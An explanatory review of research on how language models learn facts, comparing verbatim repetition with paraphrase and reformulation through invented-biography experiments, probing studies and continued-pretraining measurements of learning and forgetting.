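# How language models learn specific facts from varied restatements and from verbatim repetition

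## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A language model is a computer system that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Training on very large amounts of text also teaches the model facts, such as the capitals of countries and who wrote particular books. Some facts appear many times in the training text in identical words, and others appear in many different wordings. Researchers have spent several years trying to find out which kind of repetition teaches a fact better. The answer matters to people who want a model to learn a new subject from a few documents, and just as much to people who want to keep a private or dangerous fact out of a model.

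A language model that has trained on a fact may be able to recite it, extract it or use it. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses in its experiments the invented fact that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Suppose a model has trained on a sentence stating this. It recites the fact if it completes the opening "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when" with the rest of that sentence. It extracts the fact if it can answer a question worded differently from the training text, such as by saying that zorvathine melts when asked what happens to it at low temperatures. It uses the fact if it can work out that a zorvathine flask could not hold liquid nitrogen, which also requires knowing that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C.

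### Reciting, extracting and using

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pointed out that a model may correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" and still fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. In their experiments, models trained on a single wording of each invented person's biography often could not answer any question about the facts in it.

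A model can recall a fact from one prompt and fail to recall it from another that is worded almost the same way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on statements of the form "The capital of X is Y", with invented countries and capitals. When prompted with the opening of the same statement, the model produced the right capital for 99.5% of the facts they tested. The figure was 88.5% with the prompt "The capital city of X is" and zero with a list entry, "- Capital of X:". The list-entry figure was still zero after training four times as long.

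So extraction is a matter of degree, and a study has to decide how many kinds of question a model must answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses a strict standard. In this paper, a model *encodes* a fact if it usually supplies the fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers all four of a set of questions correctly, including two backward questions that give what would normally be the answer and ask for the subject. By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Backward questions are especially hard for language models, so the 25–33% figure overstates how often rewording alone makes them fail. Still, much of these models' apparent ignorance is a failure to recall facts they have encoded.

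Using a fact is harder still. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and counted only cases where the model could answer each component question separately. With written-out reasoning switched off, the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, compared with 100% when the prompt contained the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests, based on earlier work on the internals of such models, that this is partly because a model may retrieve the linking item (here, the director's name) but not use it in its later layers.

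A model that fails to use a fact may still have learned it well, because it may be poor at combining facts in general. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's paper, every model gave a person's birth year correctly at least 99% of the time when asked directly. Most fell to near random guessing when they had to work out the answer through another person.

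O'Neill and colleagues allow for this by running the untrained model with the fact in its prompt. It scores 91% with the fact and 4% without it, which gives the range within which any training method can succeed. They also grade each answer twice, strictly on whether it reaches the required conclusion and leniently on whether it contains the fact. In reply to the flask question, "zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes only the lenient grade. A wide gap between the two scores indicates that a model can repeat a fact but do little else with it.

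### How training text changes a model

Training is a long series of predictions and corrections. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare this next-token prediction to a game in which one player guesses a hidden passage word by word and the other corrects each wrong guess. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers it uses to compute its output, to make the right token more probable next time. Metals normally melt when heated, so a model that hasn't been trained on the zorvathine sentence will favor "heated" there. Training on the sentence shifts some of that probability to "cooled".

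*Pretraining* is this procedure applied to an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. *Continued pretraining* applies it to new text, such as a folder of papers on zorvathine, after pretraining has ended. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with answers.

An *epoch* is one complete pass through a training set. An *exposure* to a fact is one occasion on which text stating the fact updates the weights. If the zorvathine sentence occurs once in the set, three epochs give the model three exposures to the fact. Training usually averages the errors over a batch of sequences before each update, and the number of sequences in the batch is the *batch size*. O'Neill and colleagues used a batch size of one, so each update on the text about zorvathine used no other text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language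 Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used batch sizes of 128 and 2,048. At the larger size, a single passage supplies at most one of the 2,048 sequences in a batch.

Right-or-wrong scores miss the small steps by which a model learns, so many studies track the *log-probability* of the answer. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far, added up over the tokens:

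log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(next answer token | question, earlier answer tokens)

If "cooled" has a probability of 1 in 1,000, its log-probability is −6.9, and at 1 in 10 it is −2.3. Pretraining minimizes the same quantity with the sign reversed. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, also by Jurafsky and Martin, defines the training loss as the negative log-probability of the correct next token, averaged over the batch.

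A single exposure changes this number very little. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared documents included once in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, with partner documents held out of it. The exposure raised log-probability by about 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. A passage of a hundred tokens becomes roughly nine times more probable, but its probability is still tiny.

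Chang and colleagues used log-probabilities to track three levels of learning that correspond roughly to reciting, extracting and using a fact. They trained a model on a passage about an invented government of Mars, then measured the probability it gave to a key phrase at the end of a sentence copied from the passage, a reworded sentence, and a sentence that drew on several parts of the passage. This method can detect small gains, but the correct word can become more likely without becoming the model's answer. For example, a model that gives "cooled" a probability of 1 in 10 may still give "heated" a higher one.

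Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model is able to recall, because a model can recognize an answer that it wouldn't produce unaided. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition of facts emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families.

### Repetition, paraphrase and reformulation

Ten exposures to the zorvathine fact can take different forms. *Verbatim repetition* means training on exactly the same text more than once, for example on the sentence "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" ten times. A *paraphrase* keeps the content but changes the wording or the order of sentences, as in "Below −10 °C, the metal zorvathine turns liquid." A *reformulation* moves the same knowledge into another genre or context, such as a reply on a home-repair forum: "If that hinge is zorvathine, one night at −15 °C will leave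 you with a puddle. Fit a steel one."

*Restatement* covers both paraphrases and reformulations. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, strictly separate the two. They call reformulations "auxiliary views". To produce them, they had language models rewrite scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports as blog posts, textbook chapters and forum-style questions with answers. Other researchers combine paraphrases and reformulations. O'Neill and colleagues' varied examples include rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in a concrete scenario, and contrasts with the common knowledge that the fact contradicts.

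Researchers use invented facts, such as facts about a made-up metal, because they know the model had no earlier exposure to them and can count every later one. Most real facts appear in a web-trained model's training text an unknown number of times and in unknown wordings. If the model names Lincoln's birthplace, nobody can tell whether it extracted the answer from a biography or had trained on that very question. Allen-Zhu and Li note that removing such questions from the training text wouldn't settle this, since the same question could remain in French or in ungrammatical English.

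A model may be able to guess even invented facts, because another language model usually wrote them. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) therefore put each question about their fictional events to the model that had written the documents, without showing it the documents, and used only the questions it could not answer in their multiple-choice tests. Even then, training on some of the events raised scores on questions about events left out of training, though slightly less than on questions about the events used in training. The trained models had evidently learned some general patterns in these fictions, so the safest measure of learning is how much better a model scores on invented facts it trained on than on invented facts it did not.

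Invented facts can also conflict with what a model has already learned. Zorvathine, for example, contradicts ordinary physics, and O'Neill and colleagues caution that fine-tuning behaves differently on such facts. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using real documents published after the model's training data ended, and they searched that data to confirm that the documents were absent.

### What a fair comparison needs

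Suppose one model trains repeatedly on the zorvathine sentence, another trains on restatements of it, and the second answers more questions correctly. We can attribute the difference to variety only if both models had the same amount of training on the fact, and the restatements neither gave practice in the form of the test questions nor added information missing from the original sentence.

"The same amount" can mean equal exposures or equal tokens, and the choice matters most for reformulations, which tend to be long. Ten repetitions of a ten-word sentence total 100 words, while ten 200-word forum replies total 2,000, so matching exposures gives the reformulations twenty times as much text. Matching tokens instead means repeating the bare sentence 200 times, which may be enough to do harm. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, verbatim repetition stopped helping after about 20 exposures,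 and performance then fell sharply. Their main comparisons match tokens, so they reran those comparisons with half the extra copies and with none, and the auxiliary views kept their advantage. Neither way of matching is simply correct, so a result that holds under both is stronger evidence.

The form of the test question is easier to overlook. Restatements often include questions with answers, so a model trained on them practices answering as well as seeing the fact. To test the effect of such practice, Jang and colleagues first trained another copy of their model on a separate set of capitals, in five forms that included questions and commands. Both copies then trained on the same new capitals, written only as statements. The list prompt, which had failed for every fact in the first copy, worked for 97.7% of them in the copy with earlier practice, although neither copy had trained on list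 entries. Even practice on wrong capitals brought the figure to 63.9%. Paraphrases that remained plain statements barely helped. A small amount of earlier training on them yielded 0.3% on the list prompt, compared with 38.1% for the same amount of training on other forms of request. Restatements that include a few questions could therefore lead to higher scores than verbatim repetition on a question test, even if varied wording did not help the model learn the fact.

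O'Neill and colleagues faced a version of this problem because some of their varied examples worked out a consequence of the fact, much as the test questions ask the model to do. As a control, they trained on 24 prompts that asked only for recall or restatement. The gap between lenient and strict scores was 27.4 percentage points after training on the repeated statement and 5.4 after training on these prompts, so the worked consequences can't be the whole explanation. The prompts still gave practice in a wider range of requests than the repeated statement did, and Jang and colleagues' results make that difference hard to dismiss.

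The remaining danger is that a restatement may add information. The forum reply about the hinge states a practical conclusion that the original sentence leaves to the reader, and a language model that writes restatements may also add facts it learned elsewhere. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of machine-written training text, raises this possibility. Training on 10 billion tokens of web text used twice gave an accuracy of 45.5%, and 20 billion tokens of fresh web text gave 46.2%, while the study's own synthetic text gave 50.4%. The gain over fresh text could come from better presentation or from knowledge that the generating model added.

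Lee and colleagues tested in two ways whether the auxiliary views taught facts that the models writing them had added from their own knowledge. First, they counted how often the phrases that answered their test questions occurred in each kind of text. The phrases were less frequent in the auxiliary views than in the originals or the paraphrases, though this count would miss answers given in other words. Second, they had about ten different models write the auxiliary views, and the models that knew more about the subject did not produce texts that taught it better. The sample is small, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the benefit came from the models' own knowledge.

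Studies differ on all these points, which explains some of their disagreements. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, showed models each fact 100 times, in one, ten or a hundred wordings, and found that variety made a clear difference only for very small models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording made facts extractable, but they used a different test. Their models had to produce the right answer exactly, while Lv and colleagues' models only had to assign it a higher probability than three wrong ones. Variety could help a model produce an answer without affecting its score on a test of recognition.

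Whether paraphrase helps also depends on training conditions unrelated to wording, such as batch size. Lee and colleagues observe that Allen-Zhu and Li found gains from paraphrase using a batch size of 96, while Chang and colleagues found none using 2,048. In Lee and colleagues' own runs, on only six documents, the advantage of paraphrase over repetition shrank as batch size grew. At a batch size of 256, repetition led to better factual recall than paraphrase in two of the model sizes they tried.

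## Small models trained from scratch on invented biographies

The claim that varied restatement makes facts extractable comes largely from Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models only on short biographies of invented people. Later work has reproduced the main result but narrowed it, finding that the order of facts in a text matters at least as much as the wording, and that varied text is only one of several ways to make a fact extractable.

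### How the experiment worked

The basic data set covers 100,000 people. Each has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, and the city where the employer has its headquarters. A program picked the first five at random, independently of one another. The headquarters city depends on the employer, so everyone who works for Meta Platforms works in Menlo Park. The program then wrote one sentence per attribute, using one of about fifty templates for each. The biography of Anya Briar Forger says that she was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, attended MIT, majored in communications, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In the simplest version, each person has one biography, the six sentences come in the same order for everyone, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

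Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million weights on these biographies for about 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in half of the set, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The model had trained on the biographies of the people in the test but not on any questions about them, so fine-tuning could teach it the form of the questions and answers but not the test answers themselves.

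This comparison is fairer than most because training lasted equally long for every version of the data. A person with five biographies therefore appeared as many times in total as a person with one, and each of the five texts appeared about a fifth as often as a single text would. The templates add no information about anyone, and every model had the same practice in answering questions.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
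|---|---|
| One text, sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One text, sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order for everyone | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The 9.7% in the top row overstates the model's ability. More than half of that average comes from birth dates, which the model got right 33% of the time, and always answering "New York" would give the right employer city for 13.7% of people. Yet the model had memorized the biographies themselves. When it processed one, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy.

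More repetition did not help. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model with 682 million weights on the single biographies for 1,350 passes. Its answers about the other half of the people were still nearly always wrong. They tried many fine-tuning settings, including a light method that changes few of the weights, so the model is unlikely to have stored the facts in an accessible form and then lost them during fine-tuning.

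Lee and colleagues attribute the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% to paraphrasing. That is accurate if paraphrasing includes reordering, but the intermediate results show that much of the gain required no new words. Accuracy was 4.4% with a single shuffle of the same six sentences and 70% with five shuffles. Five different wordings in a fixed order reached only 41%. A company that used a language model to reword its documents sentence by sentence, without changing the order, would therefore be using the less effective method.

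### Why a fixed order makes facts hard to extract

When a model reaches "She had a professional role at" in Anya's biography, the text has already given her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. Training rewards the model for making her employer, "Meta Platforms", more probable at that point, and the model can use any of those earlier details to do so.

A birth date and birth city together identify a person almost as well as a name does. There are 67,200 possible birth dates (200 years, 12 months and 28 days), so with 100,000 people, each person shares a birth date with about 1.5 others on average. Adding one of 200 birth cities gives 13.4 million combinations, and fewer than 1% of people share both date and city with anyone else. A model can therefore learn that a person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works for Meta Platforms, and its predictions will be nearly perfect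 even if it has never connected the employer with the name. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic". It fails when someone asks where Anya Briar Forger works, because the question contains the name and none of the other details.

The model could also link the employer to the name, but a fixed text does not favor this. Birth dates are the exception because they come directly after the name, leaving no other detail to predict them from. The model also did best on birth dates.

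Shuffling changes which clues come before the employer. Birth date and birth city both precede it in only a third of the possible orders. In a sixth of them, the employer comes right after the name, so only the name can predict it. A rule based on the name therefore works in every order, while one based on date and city works only some of the time. New wording in a fixed order still puts the date and city before the employer each time, so the model can keep using them as a shortcut, though the exact string of preceding words presumably becomes a less reliable clue. A shortcut also still works after a single shuffle, because each person's one text repeats in the same order. Birth dates no longer always come right after the name, however, which would explain why 4.4% is even lower than 9.7%.

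### What the probes found

To check this account, Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict a person's attribute from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. They kept the model's weights frozen, apart from a small adjustment to the layer that takes in the tokens. If a classifier this simple can predict the employer at some point in the biography, the model has already retrieved it by then.

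One experiment placed probes just before each of the six attributes. In models trained on single fixed-order biographies, the probe just after the name identified the employer about 2% of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common employer. Accuracy stayed that low after the birth date, birth city and university, and jumped to nearly 100% only at the last token before the employer. In models trained on five shuffled wordings, accuracy was nearly 100% just after the name.

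The intermediate versions separate the effect of order from that of wording. The probe after the name identified the first token of the employer 5.5% of the time with five wordings in a fixed order, and 97% of the time with one wording in five orders. A second kind of probe was given only the person's name, and its accuracy closely tracked how well each model answered questions after fine-tuning.

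Low accuracy at the name shows that the model has not tied the employer to the name. To find out what the model uses instead, Allen-Zhu and Li built another data set in which three pairs of sentences stayed together in a fixed order while the pairs moved around: birth date before birth city, university before major, and employer before the employer's city. Probes were much better at predicting the second attribute of a pair once the first had appeared. The model had evidently linked one attribute to another, as the shortcut account predicts.

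Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found the same dependence in larger models that had already had ordinary pretraining. They trained three models of about 3 to 4 billion weights on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people, and then on questions about half of them. When they cut the biographies down to the name and the words that introduce an attribute, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", a probe on the Llama model predicted occupations only 47.8% as accurately as with all of the preceding text. The shortcut of relying on the other details therefore seems to be only partial in models that already know English.

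Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. It still could not answer questions about most attributes, so a fixed reading direction isn't the root of the problem. For example, the model had learned to predict "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it, which it could do largely without linking the city to a person. It did better on birth dates and majors, whose words are mostly independent of their neighbors.

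### Questions in the training text

Models can also learn to answer questions about people without seeing varied biographies, if pretraining includes questions about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person one fixed biography and mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning. The model then answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, accuracy was 77.7%.

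The model first learned the answers to the training questions, then the biographies of the people those questions were about, and only later the biographies of the other people. Its accuracy on questions about the other people rose last. The name is the only clue in a question, so the model has to tie attributes to names for the half of the people covered by the training questions, and it then stores the other half in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test. Their training mixture was unusual in that 80% of the text was questions and answers, and smaller shares worked less well.

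Zhang and colleagues repeated this comparison, and in their models mixed training beat training in two separate stages by more than 38 percentage points. Models trained either way stored the biographies equally well, but they differed in whether a question and the matching biography sentence produced similar internal states. For one attribute, the two states were similar enough to allow recall in 76% of cases after mixed training and in 20% after training in stages. Removing the surrounding text also reduced probe accuracy less after mixed training. With only the name and the introducing words, the probe for occupations kept 81.6% of its accuracy.

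These results weaken the most pessimistic claim in Part 3.1, that a model may be unable to retrieve a fact it memorized without variation, however it is later fine-tuned. That claim held for one way of memorizing, in which the surrounding text gives better clues to the fact than the person's name does. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had models memorize facts by rote, then made those facts usable by fine-tuning the models on a few meaningful prompts.

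### How varied text about some people helps with others

In the data with five shuffles and no new wording, about 40% of people have no version in which the employer comes directly after the name. Yet the probe found the employer at that position for 97% of people. Apparently, a model that has to link employers to names for many people does so for others too.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this directly by adding a second group of 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities. Each celebrity had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, while each of the original people still had a single text in one random order. They pretrained a model on both groups and fine-tuned it on questions about celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. In the version with biographies written by Llama, accuracy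 rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

General practice with English does not explain this, because the model still did poorly on the questions when text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrity biographies. The gain was also smaller when the original people's sentences came in a fixed order and the celebrities' did not. The model seems to learn a way of storing this kind of fact from the celebrity biographies and apply it to the original people. So a fact that occurs in only one wording may still be extractable if the training data contain plenty of varied text about similar facts.

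Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, derived a related effect mathematically. They analyzed a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. In pretraining, the model learns to produce an answer from a subject and a phrase such as "was born in" or "hails from". A question contains the subject but none of these phrases, so fine-tuning has to teach the model to treat the question format as a substitute for them. Each fine-tuning question links the format to the phrases with which the model learned that fact. Once the questions have covered enough phrases, the model can also answer questions about facts it learned with a single phrase.

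Under idealized assumptions, the share of wrong answers on new questions is at most

R · exp(−nK² / 2R²)

where R is the number of phrases the language offers for the relation, K is the number of phrases used for each well-covered fact, and n is the number of fine-tuning questions. Suppose there are 50 phrases and 5,000 questions. With one phrase per fact the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. With two it gives 92%, and with three 0.6%. Variety enters as a square, so a few extra wordings can make a large difference. Xu and Chen also trained GPT-2 from scratch on real films and their directors, and its accuracy on new films rose with both the number of phrasings and the number of fine-tuning questions.

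However, the formula leaves out the main obstacle in the biography experiment, which is that a model can learn to predict a fact from the attributes before it instead of from the person's name. Each of Xu and Chen's training sentences holds only one fact, so it has no earlier attributes. With roughly the dimensions of the biography experiment, 50 templates and questions about 50,000 people, the formula predicts an error below 1% even with one wording per fact. The actual model failed because it hadn't tied the employer to the name, even though it had far more questions than it needed to link the question format to every phrase. Extraction can fail for either reason, and more fine-tuning questions address only the link to the question format.

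### Variety and the speed of learning

Final accuracy doesn't show the drawbacks of variety during training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the biographies to follow learning step by step. They wrote 25 templates for each attribute and, for each person, used 20 in training and kept 5 for testing. Every biography was a new combination of templates in a new order, so their 44-million-parameter model almost never trained on the same text twice. They then measured how well the model predicted each person's attributes in wordings not used in its training for that person.

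The model learned in three phases. It first learned how often each city, employer and so on occurred overall. Its performance then plateaued, no better than that of a model that knew only these frequencies. Finally, it began to learn facts about particular people. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so with a large population and limited training, it could take up much of the run.

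The plateau appears to be the time the model takes to build a mechanism for recall. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and during the plateau the model paid more and more attention to the name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this was the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues gave a new, untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, and the plateau disappeared. This fits the probing results, because an error in predicting an attribute can improve what the model stores about a name only if attention connects that prediction to the name.

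A separate comparison varied the number of templates and whether the sentences changed order. Random order was crucial. Some variety in wording was also necessary, but order had a more striking effect, consistent with the 70% and 41% in the earlier experiment.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that the plateau became shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could build its recall mechanism on the frequent ones. It then learned about the rare people more slowly. Training first on a small group and then on everyone avoided much of this slowdown, and the model ended up with more facts in total. Zucchet and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the celebrity effect. But the frequent people were always described in new words, so the result gives little support for repeating texts verbatim.

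Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, simplified the problem further, using four-layer models and sequences of 50 symbols. Each fact was a pair of symbols, and each template was a pattern of filler symbols with two gaps for the pair. During training, each of the 100 facts appeared in one to nine of the ten templates. The number of exposures to each fact stayed roughly the same, so only the variety of its surroundings changed. They tested whether a model could complete the pair in templates where that fact had never appeared.

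Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates, but those trained with more variety took longer. When the position of the gaps differed between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed badly in new ones, and further training did not help. When the gaps were always in the same place, low variety only slightly delayed recall in new templates. A fixed position is therefore not harmful in itself. It did harm in the biographies because the text before the employer identified the person, whereas the filler here reveals nothing about the fact.

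The best amount of variety also depended on how long the models trained. After about 3,000 steps, an intermediate level gave the best recall in new templates, but by 16,000 steps the models with high variety had overtaken the others. Researchers could therefore conclude from a short run that variety hurts, and from a longer run of the same experiment that it helps.

Behnia and colleagues traced the delay to the final layer, which converts the model's internal numbers into probabilities for each symbol. When they replaced this layer with a fixed copy from a well-trained model, recall improved at the same pace at every level of variety. The failure at low variety had a different cause. The models always had the capacity for a solution that worked in every template and fitted the low-variety data perfectly, but training did not find it. Repairing the final layer alone made no difference to this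 failure, which disappeared only when the researchers also repaired the layers that process the input.

### Facts a model can state but not use

Even models trained on the most varied biographies often failed to use the facts they had learned. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that had trained on five shuffled wordings per person and could state nearly everyone's birth date and major. They fine-tuned these models to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The task only requires sorting twelve months into two groups, but after 10,000 examples accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

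In another test, each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary "luckiness" score, and the model had to say which of two people had the luckier major. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model was right 53.9% of the time, close to chance. When it wrote out the two majors before answering, it was right 99.6% of the time. Training with the majors written out barely helped when the model later had to answer directly. The model could recall the majors and easily learn to compare them, but it could not do both without writing out the majors first.

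Other failures came from the order of information in the training text. Models that could give a full birth date often could not give the year alone, because the year always followed the month and day in the biographies. The models almost never named the right person from a list of attributes, even when the question included all six. Five shuffled wordings of each biography did not help, because every version still put the name first. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the name. Varied text makes a fact easier to extract in the orders it includes, so teaching a model to answer "Who studied communications at MIT?" requires sentences that end with the person's name.

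### How far the results carry over

The most obvious reason for caution is that the models are small. Those in Part 3.1 have between 124 and 682 million weights, and those in *Facts in Stats* are far smaller. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in follow-up work with up to 20 million people and a model of a billion weights, so the failure isn't limited to the smallest models. However, Lv and colleagues saw a clear benefit from variety only in very small models, though on an easier test.

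The facts in these biographies are very simple. A birth city has no explanation, no consequences and no connection to anyone else's birth city. Lee and colleagues point out that such a fact is trivial to represent in text, while the best way to express a piece of medical or legal knowledge is much less obvious. Experiments with biographies can show that new wording and order help, but not whether an explanation or an example would help more.

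The templates probably make varied restatements more effective than they would be in real text. With about fifty templates per attribute and 100,000 people, roughly 2,000 people share each sentence pattern. A model has thousands of chances to learn that "originated from" and "spent her early years in" introduce the same attribute. A paraphrase of a real document may use a phrase that appears nowhere else with that kind of fact, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about English in general.

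The fixed order makes repetition look worse than it usually is. All 100,000 biographies present facts in the same order, and each person's biography is the only source about them. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the success of models trained on the web to web pages repeating information in many wordings and orders. The near-total failure in their experiment occurs when a fact appears in only one form, which is more likely for an obscure person or an internal company document than for Abraham Lincoln.

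Finally, each person appeared about 540 times during training, in a data set that contained only biographies, so the models had ample opportunity to memorize every sentence and learn which clues best predicted it. In ordinary pretraining, a rare fact may appear only a handful of times among billions of unrelated sentences. The batches are also much larger, and larger batches seem to reduce the benefit of paraphrase.

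## Invented facts inserted into the pretraining of existing models

Researchers can test what a model learns from a rare fact in ordinary pretraining by taking a partly trained model and continuing its training with unfamiliar documents mixed into its usual web text. Paraphrase helps much less in these experiments than it did with the biographies. In the two closest comparisons, both with large batches, models learned a document's facts about as well from paraphrases as from identical copies. They learned the facts better from reformulations than from either, for the same number of tokens.

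### Ten exposures, a hundred steps apart

Chang and colleagues used OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They took checkpoints that had trained on roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and continued pretraining them on OLMo's own data. Their only change was to replace part of the batch every 100 steps (updates of the weights) with invented passages like the one about the government of Mars.

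GPT-4 wrote 120 of these passages in the style of Wikipedia. The model trained on 40 of them ten times verbatim, on another 40 ten times with new wording each time, and on the last 40 once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without the passages.

Each exposure to a passage quickly raised the log-probability of the tested phrases, but it fell as the model trained on other text. The next exposure raised it from a slightly higher starting point, so the model learned a fact through many small gains, each partly lost. The gains were largest on sentences copied from the passage, smaller on reworded sentences, and smallest on sentences that combined several parts of the passage.

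Repeating identical passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of sentence, even the reworded ones. But the model forgot the identical passages faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure, performance was similar for the two groups. Unlike training on identical passages, training on paraphrases left the model almost as good at reworded sentences as at copied ones.

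The comparison has two weaknesses. Each condition used different passages, so some of the difference could come from the passages themselves. The paraphrases may also have contained less information, because Chang and colleagues told GPT-4 to reword the passages clearly and concisely. In the example they print, the paraphrase is about a third shorter than the original and presents events in the same order. It also omits a sentence about the wellbeing of "Mars' inhabitants", although the model has to supply that exact phrase to complete one of the test sentences. If this example is typical, the experiment somewhat understates what a complete paraphrase can teach and hardly tests reordering.

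### How fast the gains fade

Chang and colleagues measured learning and forgetting separately. They defined *effectivity* as the immediate gain from one exposure, calculated as the log-probability of the tested phrase at its next peak minus its log-probability just before the exposure. The peak comes some steps after the exposure because the training procedure spreads each batch's influence over several updates, so they looked for it within 50 steps.

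*Retainability* is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak. If ℓ is the log-probability of the phrase,

R(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(at the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

So R is 1 at the peak and reaches 0 when the model is back where it started. R fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000:

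R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant a is the share of the gain that the model loses each time t grows tenfold. For the model with 7 billion weights, Chang and colleagues report these values, with identical passages first and paraphrases second:

| Test sentence | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.18 |
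| Reworded | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Combining several parts | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

They write "log" without giving a base, but their other estimates only make sense in base 10. They estimate that the gain disappears after a number of tokens whose logarithm is about 11. That is 100 billion tokens in base 10, but with natural logarithms it would be about 60,000, a small fraction of one batch of 4.2 million. With natural logarithms, their decay constant of 0.25 would also mean that the whole gain disappeared in about 55 steps, yet they were still measuring it more than a thousand steps later.

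Between 10 and 1,000 steps after the peak, t grows a hundredfold, so its base-10 logarithm grows by 2. On the copied sentences, the middle checkpoint therefore loses 0.25 × 2, or 50%, of its gain from identical passages and 42% of its gain from paraphrases. On reworded sentences, which come closer to a test of extraction, the losses are 50% and 46%. These are shares of a gain in log-probability, so if training had raised a phrase's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, losing half of the gain would leave it at 1 in 100.

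The model forgot paraphrases more slowly in seven of the nine comparisons in the table, but the advantage was small and did not hold reliably in other conditions. In the 1-billion-weight model, at the middle checkpoint, the decay constants for copied and reworded sentences were 0.24 and 0.22 with identical passages, and 0.26 for both with paraphrases. Chang and colleagues also repeated the 7-billion-weight experiment with a batch size of 128 instead of 2,048. At the middle checkpoint, the constants were 0.31, 0.29 and 0.26 with identical passages, and 0.31, 0.32 and 0.26 with paraphrases. Chang and colleagues suggest that deduplication improves models because paraphrased text is forgotten more slowly, but these other runs offer little support for this explanation.

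Effectivity rose with model size but not with the amount of earlier pretraining. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from one exposure than a checkpoint trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that long pretraining helps mainly because the model sees more facts often enough to retain them.

### The learnability threshold

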